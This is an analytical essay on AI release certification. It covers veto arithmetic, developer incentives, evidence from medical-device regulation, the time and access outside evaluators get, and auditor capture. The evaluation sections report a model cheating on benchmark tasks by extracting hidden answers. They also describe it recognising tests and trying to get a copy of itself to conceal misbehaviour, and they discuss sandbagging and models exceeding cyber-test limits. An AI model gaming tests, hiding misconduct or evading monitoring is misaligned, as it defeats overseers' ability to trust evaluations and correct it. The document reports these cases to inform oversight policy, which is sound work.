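If developers decide alone, they release 3 of the 10 unsafe systems and hold back 4.5 of the 90 safe ones. If a certifier with a veto then reviews everything the developers approved, it clears 30 per cent of the 3 unsafe systems, so only 0.9 reach the public. But it also refuses 5 per cent of the 85.5 safe systems the developers approved, which raises the number of safe systems held back to about 8.8.

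| Approval needed for release | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems held back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Developer and certifier | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| Developer and certifier, with half of the certifier's refusals overridden | 1.95 | 6.6 |
| Either developer or certifier | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| Developer and any one of three certifiers | 1.97 | 4.5 |
| Developer and at least two of three certifiers | 0.65 | 5.1 |

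A minister who has no better information than the certifier and overrides half of its refusals at random releases half of the unsafe systems the certifier blocked, along with half of the safe ones.

Letting developers try three certifiers weakens the veto about as much. With three tries, an unsafe system that its developer has approved has a 66 per cent chance of passing at least one review, compared with 30 per cent if the first refusal is final. In return, the certifiers hold back almost no safe systems. These figures assume that all three certifiers are equally strict. If one were more lenient and the developer knew which, the unsafe system's chance of passing would be higher still. Resubmitting an unchanged model to the same certifier would give a developer the same advantage if each review's result were independent of the earlier ones.

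Sah and Stiglitz also consider committees in which a certain number of members must approve. If two of three certifiers must pass a system, the public gets fewer unsafe systems and loses fewer safe ones than under a single certifier's veto, because one certifier's mistake cannot decide the outcome alone. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation could come as close to perfect screening as it liked by combining hierarchies and polyarchies in enough layers, provided its reviewers did better than chance. The cost of so many reviews prevents this. Three inspections of a frontier model would need up to three times as many qualified inspectors, who are already scarce.

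### Errors that reviewers share

These benefits depend on the reviewers' mistakes being independent. If the certifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the developer, it approves every system that the developer approved. The result is 3.0 unsafe releases and 4.5 safe systems held back, the same as without a certifier.

Partial overlap is more likely. Suppose the certifier reaches its own verdict on half of the systems and in effect copies the developer's on the rest. Then 1.95 unsafe systems reach the public and 6.6 safe ones don't, the same result as when a minister overrides half of an independent certifier's refusals. A legislature that gives the certifier an absolute veto could therefore get only half the protection it expected.

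A certifier's tests of an AI system can easily overlap with the developer's. A certifier that repeats the developer's experiments may catch a false or careless result, but it will miss any danger that those experiments could not have revealed. If Tern behaved well whenever it recognised a test and badly otherwise, the developer and the certifier could both pass it in good faith. Adding more certifiers would not help much if they used the same tests, because they would miss the same problem.

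A less accurate reviewer who looks for something different may therefore be more useful than an accurate one who repeats the developer's work. In the example, an independent certifier that cleared 60 per cent of unsafe systems would still cut unsafe releases from 3.0 to 1.8, while one that exactly duplicated the developer's review would prevent none. This is a reason to let inspectors design their own tests and to have deployers do some separate testing, like the mining-district hospital's trial of the cancer detector.

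### When the extra refusals are worth it

With independent errors, the certifier's veto prevents 2.1 unsafe releases and holds back about 4.3 more safe systems. The veto is therefore worthwhile only if an unsafe release is more than about twice as harmful as holding back a safe system. This doesn't include the cost of inspections.

Sah and Stiglitz give the general condition. Let a be the share of candidates that are safe, x₁ the gain from releasing a safe one, and x₂ the loss from releasing an unsafe one. Requiring both approvals is better than accepting either one when

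a · x₁ · p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − a) · x₂ · p₂(1 − p₂).

The same condition decides whether a second reviewer's veto improves on one reviewer alone. The veto helps if the projects that one reviewer approves and the other rejects are, on average, not worth having. In the example, the certifier refuses about 6.4 systems that the developers want to release, of which 4.3 are safe. Two-thirds of these refusals are therefore mistakes, but the veto would still be worth having if unsafe releases were harmful enough.

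The threshold depends on how common unsafe systems are. If 1 candidate in 100 were unsafe, an unsafe release would have to do about 22 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal to justify the veto. If 30 in 100 were unsafe, it would have to do only half as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A model that might help someone kill thousands of people would easily meet both thresholds, but a tool that drafts letters may not, which is a good reason to limit a compulsory veto to systems with severe risks.

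The effect of a final veto also depends on what it would replace. Compared with letting developers try three certifiers, giving a single certifier the final veto stops only about 1.1 more unsafe releases and holds back 4.3 more safe systems. An unsafe release would therefore have to do about four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal to justify making the first refusal final.

Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, considered the conditions under which polyarchies do better more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. But they were writing about economic organisations in general, and few ordinary business projects can injure large numbers of uninvolved people. A year later, they noted that the case for a hierarchy may be stronger when one organisation's decision affects others.

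A dangerous ability becomes available to criminals as soon as one developer releases a model that has it, so the frontier AI industry works partly as a polyarchy, even if each developer is careful. Suppose three developers each finish an unsafe model with the same dangerous ability. If each decides alone, with the error rates in the example, the chance that at least one releases its model is 66 per cent. If each also needs a certifier's approval, the chance falls to 25 per cent. Competition makes wrongful refusals less harmful, because a hospital that can't get one safe model can probably buy a similar one. Both effects strengthen the case for a veto that covers every developer and show that one cautious company can achieve little alone.

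### How much evidence the developer gathers

The example keeps the candidates and the quality of the reviews fixed. In practice, a developer decides how much to test based partly on who will judge the results. In Henry and Ottaviani's model of this decision (*Research and the Approval Process*, 2019), a company pays for research and benefits from approval whether or not its product is good. An evaluator gains by approving a good product and loses by approving a bad one. Each research result raises or lowers their shared estimate of the chance that the product is good. The company continues until the estimate is high enough for approval, or gives up when further research no longer seems worth the money.

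Henry and Ottaviani first let the company decide when to stop testing and make a single request, which the evaluator must accept or reject. This resembles a market in which the developer chooses the tests and a hospital then decides whether to accept Tern. If the hospital would gain 1 unit from a safe system and lose 4 from an unsafe one, it will accept once it is 80 per cent confident that Tern is safe, because the expected gain (0.8 × 1) then equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). The developer has no reason to test beyond that point. A fifth of the systems accepted this way are unsafe, and on average the hospital gains nothing from the systems it accepts.

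An evaluator that can refuse approval and ask for more evidence sets a higher standard, partly because the company pays for the additional research. But because testing then takes longer and costs more, the company also gives up sooner on products that look doubtful.

In an example with invented thresholds, half of 100 systems are safe. Under the hospital's standard, developers apply when they are 80 per cent confident that a system is safe and give up at 20 per cent. Their estimates start at 50 per cent and research does not move them up or down on average, so half of the systems reach each threshold. The hospital accepts 10 unsafe systems, and developers abandon 10 safe ones. If a certifier instead demands 95 per cent confidence and developers respond by giving up at 35 per cent, only a quarter of the systems pass. About 1 of these is unsafe, but developers abandon about 26 safe ones. Those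 26 do not appear in any record of refusals because developers never submitted them.

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the evaluator can do better by announcing a standard in advance and keeping to it than by continuing to ask for more evidence. It sets a somewhat lower standard than it would otherwise require, which encourages the company to continue its research. Neither side is worse off, and usually both gain. Henry and Ottaviani suggest that American drug regulation made this change. A 1938 law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ask for more evidence, and amendments in 1962 let it set standards before research began.

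An AI certifier would find it hard to follow that example at first, because AI models still have no agreed list of requirements. Until one exists, a certifier with a veto would probably keep adding demands as it learned, an arrangement that ranks below a fixed standard in Henry and Ottaviani's model.

The comparison between company and evaluator control is less favourable to a veto. If research were free and delay harmless, an evaluator with a fixed standard would make no errors. Once research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, letting the company decide when to apply produces better results overall, because the company does more research on doubtful products and brings good ones to market earlier.

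This result should be applied to AI with care, because AI differs from Henry and Ottaviani's model in two ways that strengthen the case for an outside veto. First, Henry and Ottaviani measure welfare by adding the company's payoff to the evaluator's. If the evaluator is a hospital thinking of its own patients, this sum leaves out the harm to a power company that criminals might attack with the same AI system. Second, they assume that the company cannot hide unfavourable results, whereas AI developers mostly decide what outsiders see.

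### Initiative and overruling

A veto may also affect how hard a developer's staff look for better safeguards. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a subordinate who investigates possible projects and recommends one to a superior, who may also investigate. If she learns enough, she chooses the project she prefers. Otherwise, she approves his recommendation. His work therefore affects the outcome only when she has not found her own answer. If she finds it half the time, his reward for additional effort falls by half, and he investigates less.

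If certifiers routinely replaced a developer's safeguards with their own, the developer's researchers could have less reason to invent new ones. A certifier who can only accept or refuse a system interferes less, because the developer still chooses how to fix the problem.

The effect also depends on what the certifier checks. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement. In those cases, more checking makes people behave better. Verifying that the developer ran the tests it promised is a similar case. A certifier has more reason to worry about discouraging initiative when it hopes the developer will discover unfamiliar dangers.

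A certifier's veto may also make developers less candid. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the superior's may withhold information that she could use to overrule him. *Certified Safe* predicts that approval regulation will make developers more open. Which prediction holds probably depends on the burden of proof. If the certifier must show that Tern is unsafe, the developer benefits from withholding information, but if the developer must show that Tern is safe, withholding it leads to refusal. Even then, the developer gains by leaving out a bad result that the certifier doesn't know to ask for.

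Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which the subordinate may go ahead without permission but the superior can stop the project later at some cost. This preserves more of the subordinate's initiative than prior approval does, and more of the superior's control than full delegation does. The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act works roughly this way, at least for hosted models.

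### Relying on the certifier, or building to pass

A developer may test less because it expects someone else to catch its mistakes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a similar problem can arise between a developer and a company that adapts its model. The developer first invests in safety, the adapting company adds more, and they share the revenue. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

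Invented numbers can illustrate the simplest version of the model. Each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 4, which the developer and the adapting company split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 and each company makes a profit of 3. Now the regulator makes the adapting company alone responsible for ensuring that the product has at least 1.9 units. The developer adds nothing, because the adapting company must still reach 1.9, and the developer's profit rises to 3.8. The adapting company's profit falls to 0.19, just enough to keep it in business. The product ends up with 1.9 units of safety, less than it had before the rule.

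Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimum standards for both companies avoid this problem and can leave both better off. The comparison with certification is imperfect, because a certifier inspects a model without making it safer. But the same remedy applies, so a law that creates a certifier should also require the developer to do its own testing, and the certifier should check that it did.

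If developers stopped screening the 100 systems and sent them all to the certifier, the certifier would clear 3.0 unsafe systems and hold back 4.5 safe ones. This is the same result as leaving the decision to developers, so adding the certifier would bring no benefit. The result could be worse if developers also trained their models to pass the certifier's tests without making them safer. If the certifier then cleared 60 per cent of unsafe systems, 6.0 would reach the public, twice as many as with no certifier.

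A lenient test may also attract unsafe systems. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) considers a regulator that charges developers a fee to apply for approval. All developers with non-compliant models will apply if the chance of wrongful approval exceeds the fee divided by the value of the market. With a fee of $1 million and a market worth $100 million, they will apply if that chance is above 1 per cent. If it is 30 per cent, as in the example, the fee would have to exceed $30 million to deter them. Few start-ups could afford that, so a more accurate test is the better solution.

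The prospect of refusal can also shift developers towards safer products, as *Certified Safe* argues. If it halved the number of unsafe candidates from 10 to 5, a developer and a certifier who both remained careful would let through 0.45 of them on average. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) supports part of this argument. In its model of companies that sell access to AI and the firms that buy it, audits and fines raise investment in safety but also reduce profits and may slow adoption. None of these models can show which response would dominate among real developers, because that depends on how accurate the tests are and how much a failure costs.

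### Evidence from medical devices

No known study compares AI releases under different veto arrangements. Wang comes closest, but his ratings are not based on what anyone released. There are also too few frontier developers and binding refusals for such a comparison to be informative yet. The best evidence comes from medical devices, because private notified bodies approve them in Europe and a public authority, the FDA, approves them in the United States.

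*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) examines coronary stents, the tubes that hold open narrowed arteries, from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it 10 months earlier. But Americans had much better evidence. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 85 per cent of FDA-approved stents but for only 20 per cent of those sold solely in Europe. The published trials averaged 1,313 patients for the FDA-approved stents and 280 for the Europe-only stents.

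Grennan and Town estimate that American requirements came close to the best balance between access and evidence, and that Europe would have gained from longer trials. European doctors also benefited from American testing. As results came in, they used the stents being tested in America more often and more steadily. They learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient. For AI, this suggests that published test results can help people far outside a certifier's jurisdiction, and that releasing a system doesn't by itself reveal whether it was safe.

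The study can't show whether a public authority makes better decisions than a private certifier. The FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, while the European bodies certified only its safety. If Europe had kept its private certifiers and adopted the American standard, much of the difference might have disappeared.

Delays also vary widely between products. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined 27 devices newly approved in Europe and found that only 7 also had FDA approval. The lag between the two markets was three to seven years.

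Safety records are even harder to interpret. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that devices approved in Europe before the United States are more likely to have safety alerts and recalls. European certifiers may have been too lenient, or manufacturers may have taken their riskier devices to Europe first. Within the United States, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that devices approved by the FDA's stricter route, which handles the high-risk devices, had 2.7 times the recall hazard of those cleared by its lighter one. Because the devices differ in risk, this is no evidence that strict review makes them more dangerous. A comparison of certified and uncertified AI models would be misleading for the same reason if only the most capable models needed a certificate.

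Even a strict review protects people only from the products it covers. *Medical Device Regulation*, a commentary in PLoS Medicine, cites an analysis of the FDA's high-risk recalls over five years. In 78 per cent of those recalls, the FDA had not considered the device high-risk at approval or had exempted it from review. An AI veto that applies only above a fixed computing threshold has the same weakness, because it cannot stop a dangerous system that falls below the threshold.

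## Whether an outside inspector can know enough in time

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the nonprofit SecureBio tested the model's abilities in biology. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had no veto, but with one it would have had to decide whether to block one of the world's most capable models based on four days of evidence.

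### What an inspector needs

An inspector needs at least two versions of the model, one with safeguards to see what an ordinary customer could do with it, and one without to see what a criminal could do after getting around the safeguards. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the customer version refused a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, so testing only that version would have missed what the model could do. A version without trained refusals usually found a way past one commercial system, though a criminal would find the method inconvenient.

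Refusals can also distort test scores. In another assessment, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35 to 90 per cent of the questions in two biology tests, but outscored the model under assessment on the questions they answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have underestimated both models.

The tests must also cover the tools around a model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A model that can run code and work for hours may succeed at tasks it would fail in conversation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the surrounding software can greatly change the same model's performance.

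Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model requests and reads its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal calculations and the ability to train it further on chosen data, which can bring out hidden abilities. White-box access lets the evaluator study and modify all the model's internal workings. Deeper access lets evaluators find dangers that questioning alone misses, but it also gives them information that could help a rival copy the model or a criminal defeat its safeguards. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

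Documents and interviews show what the company does with the model. An inspector can compare the written release procedure with records of past decisions, then ask staff whether they follow it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model.

Inspectors need computing power because rare failures take many trials to find. If Tern's chance of doing something dangerous in one trial is p, its chance of getting through n trials without doing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. After 300 clean trials, an inspector can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 1 in 100. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. If each trial lasts eight hours, finishing all 3,000 in four days would require 250 copies of Tern running day and night.

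Finally, the inspector needs a standard. OpenAI's definition of its Critical level for cybersecurity refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and an outside certifier would have to decide how many systems count as "many". Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, because the technology changes quickly. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, are working on common measurement methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Shared methods would make results easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

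### Checking the developer's tests or running different ones

Outside assessors may check a developer's tests, use different methods or lend it expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls these functions confirmation, robustness and supplementation. To confirm a developer's results, assessors may rerun tests, especially those with results close to a danger threshold. This can expose coding mistakes or show that a small change in wording alters the result. Assessors may also check whether the developer's conclusions follow from its evidence, or whether a test measures the right thing. A hacking exercise, for example, might require only puzzle-solving rather than real offensive skill.

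Robustness assessments can include attacks on the safeguards. A certifier with a veto would need both confirmation and robustness assessments, since repeating the developer's tests alone would miss the same problems those tests missed. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. That is reasonable if someone other than the developer has checked how far the model is from the threshold.

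Confirmation also requires more information than developers usually publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on their chemical and biological tests with a list of what such reports should disclose. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. These models date from 2025, so current reports may differ.

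### What each AI Assurance Level establishes

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Higher levels require more time and access and leave fewer of the company's claims unchecked. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
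|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Standard tests found no glaring danger in one system | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
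| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats some of the company's tests, interviews staff from several departments, and checks that customers are getting the model the auditor examined. At AAL-3, the auditor may investigate any system or decision. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties, and think a safety agreement between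 the United States and China might need it.

The paper that defines the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) places the best current practice at AAL-1. It recommends that level as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. SecureBio had four days with Astra, which is less time than even an AAL-1 audit takes. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but it probably falls short on access because OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview.

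The higher levels mostly protect better against a dishonest or careless company, but they can't make up for gaps in the science. Even an AAL-3 auditor could miss an unknown weakness in the best methods for making models behave as intended. If nobody knew how to test for a particular danger, auditors could approve an unsafe model even if Tern's developer were completely open with them.

### Days instead of weeks

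According to Charnock and colleagues, Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

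Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests, build the software a model needs to show its full abilities, or repeat tests that went wrong. According to UK AISI, its French counterpart advises evaluators with limited time and resources to work out first which findings would affect the decision. This helps them use a short period well, but some questions that matter to the decision will still go unanswered.

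SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biological safeguards only after OpenAI had given the model to a limited group of organisations. The model refused 66 per cent of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent. A certifier who had to decide before the limited release would not have had this result.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because AI companies have all the bargaining power. A veto would change that by letting a certifier withhold approval until it had enough time. But twenty business days is four weeks, a considerable delay when only ten weeks separated the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol from that of Astra. Evaluators could start earlier on unfinished versions, but would then have to show that later changes didn't affect their findings.

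### One model, three measurements

Time alone does not make a test reliable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

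METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the test can reliably measure.

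Suppose the law banned the release of models with a time horizon above 40 hours. By the main estimates, Sol would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under the other two. None of the three rules is obviously right. Treating cheating as failure may underestimate what a model could do for someone who doesn't care how it gets results, but treating it as success may overestimate the model, because finding a flaw in a test doesn't prove the model could have done the task.

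METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on long-term trends and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be correct, but it relied partly on the developer's figures. A certifier in the same position would have had no independent result on which to base a veto.

Testing can itself also be dangerous. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of cyber tests. Some of these tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities. Inspectors therefore need secure facilities as well as technical skill, which further limits how many organisations can do the work.

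### Models that recognise a test

Tests are a poor guide to how a model will behave in use if the model can tell testing from use. METR observed that Sol was considerably aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade or reward it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to study models that believe nobody is watching.

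Good test results are harder to interpret when a model may have recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues recount that Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed little deception in tests. The model might have been honest, or it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests.

METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious Sol's cheating and concealment were. OpenAI had detected and reported similar behaviour, so it would probably notice worse tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. In incidents OpenAI reported, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring, because finding out requires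 deep access to the company's internal systems.

Some tests are useful even if a model recognises them. Correct answers to hard biology questions show that the model has the knowledge. Poor answers are weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge, because it might deliberately withhold what it knows. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of very long-term goals. But he also thinks it is very difficult to infer from a test how a model will behave in other settings. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

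### What an update does to a certificate

A certificate applies to the version the inspector examined. Suppose a certifier approves an AI system in January, when it can't run code, and in March the developer lets it run code and relaxes a filter. The model's weights are the same, but the January test results no longer describe the product. Brundage and colleagues list many other changes that can have this effect, including new instructions to the model, different sources of information, and software that sends some requests to another model.

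An inspector's findings can be out of date before release, because the model may change during a long evaluation. SecureBio had access to several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported results for the one it was told was representative of the launch. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that even an unchanged system needs repeated tests, because the same input can produce different outputs.

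Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated monitoring would cover smaller changes between reviews.

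If the law required a certificate for sale, it would also have to say whether customers could keep using a model while its certificate was under review. If every change suspended the certificate, a developer could not quickly repair a dangerous flaw without taking the model offline. If the certificate stayed valid until the next annual audit, a developer could get a cautious version approved and then loosen its safeguards. A sensible compromise would let developers strengthen safeguards immediately and notify the certifier, but require approval before they add tools, relax filters or train the model further. The certifier would need its own monitoring to check that developers were classifying changes honestly.

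### What to do when the evidence is inconclusive

After all this testing, an inspector may still be unable to say whether a model is safe. One rule for such cases is to allow release unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, and the other is to wait until the developer shows that it is safe enough. The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act follows the first rule, because the Secretary of Commerce must find an imminent danger. The licensing process in *Certified Safe* follows the second, because the developer must satisfy every requirement before release.

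Suppose the certifier of an AI system called Tern wants 95 per cent confidence that Tern gives dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. After 300 trials without a failure, the certifier has no evidence of danger, but it has shown only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. Tern would go on sale under a rule that allows release unless the certifier finds danger, but a rule that requires the certifier to confirm the lower rate first would delay release until Tern had passed about 2,700 more trials without a failure.

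Supporters of release argue that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use, so a certifier who demands proof could refuse anything. Hospitals would then go without useful tools, they say, and companies might lack a model that could help them find flaws in their own networks before criminals do. A less careful developer might release a similar model anyway. Real use also provides evidence that tests can't, and the developer can withdraw a hosted model if problems appear. This last argument depends on someone collecting the evidence, which largely didn't happen with stents in ordinary use in Europe. It also doesn't apply to models with published weights, which can't be withdrawn.

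Supporters of waiting reply that if inconclusive results led to release, a developer would gain by giving inspectors four days instead of twenty. They also argue that some errors are too serious to correct after release, and that clean results deserve less trust now that models can recognise tests. However, waiting can penalise an honest developer for a gap in the science that cooperation would not close.

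When an inspector can't reach a conclusion in time, the reason should affect who bears the burden of the uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Auditors could do the same when a company allows needlessly little time for testing. If the developer has cooperated fully and the question can't be answered with current science, the case for waiting depends on how much harm is possible and whether the developer could still withdraw the model after release. That case is strongest for dangerous models whose weights would be published.

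A certifier may also be able to approve part of a product, restricting the most dangerous abilities to a small group while testing continues, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber capabilities. It would then have to test whether the restriction held. SecureBio's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that safeguards can let a third of high-risk requests through.

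## Whether an inspector stays independent of the company it inspects

An inspector with enough time and access may still approve an unsafe model if refusing would hurt its own interests. This is capture, in which an inspector or regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. Bribery is the crudest form, but an inspector may also want the company to hire it again, need permission to study the next model, employ people who hope to work for the company, or have come to share the company's view of what is safe. Even an independent inspector has little influence if the company can keep the findings private.

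### Payment and evaluator shopping

Suppose Tern's developer pays a certifier $1 million a year and would take its business elsewhere if Tern failed. Over five years, an honest refusal would cost the certifier $5 million. If it passed Tern while believing it unsafe and somebody found out, it would lose its licence and its other clients, worth $50 million. A certifier that cared only about money would pass Tern if it put the chance of exposure below 10 per cent. More generally, it inflates its verdict when

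B > q · L,

where B is the business it would lose by refusing, q is the chance of exposure, and L is what exposure would cost it. B is large when one client provides most of a certifier's income, as would happen if five or ten private regulators shared six frontier developers. The expected penalty, q · L, is small when the harm takes years to appear or nobody can trace it back to the certificate.

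A certifier that refuses to approve a system can lose the developer's business because of evaluator shopping, in which a company picks the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. If a developer could not change its certifier, the certifier would lose nothing by refusing.

The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes how credit rating agencies behaved before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundle, hoping for AAA, the safest rating. If an agency's employee thought a bundle didn't deserve it, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. By Scholl's account, an agency that stayed out of the booming market would have lost its share immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival. The agencies had government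 certification, as California's independent verification organisations (IVOs) will.

Scholl is arguing against AI auditors, but statistical research on ratings points the same way. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Another study found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The agency evidently already had people who could judge the products better, so more expertise alone would not have fixed its ratings.

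### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues describe earlier research on third-party audit markets, including a 2012 paper by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, as mainly theoretical. They tested the incentives directly in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

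Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees, a little under $500, for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees to do properly at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study. Under the rules, auditors needed fresh certification every two years, an audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and a plant with a bad report could face a fine or closure.

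The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system for two years.

| | Existing system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
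| Fee | Whatever the two agreed, 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors knew about | Unannounced, on a random 20 per cent of readings |

Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class, did the repeat checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically 10 days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to these checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

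Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the existing system. Auditors at these plants falsely reported readings within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits, and many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not due only to better firms joining the experiment.

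About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. Under the existing system, the plant chose and paid its auditor, and the reports were not honest even though audits were compulsory and auditors had to be certified, could serve one client for only a limited time, and risked losing their certificates.

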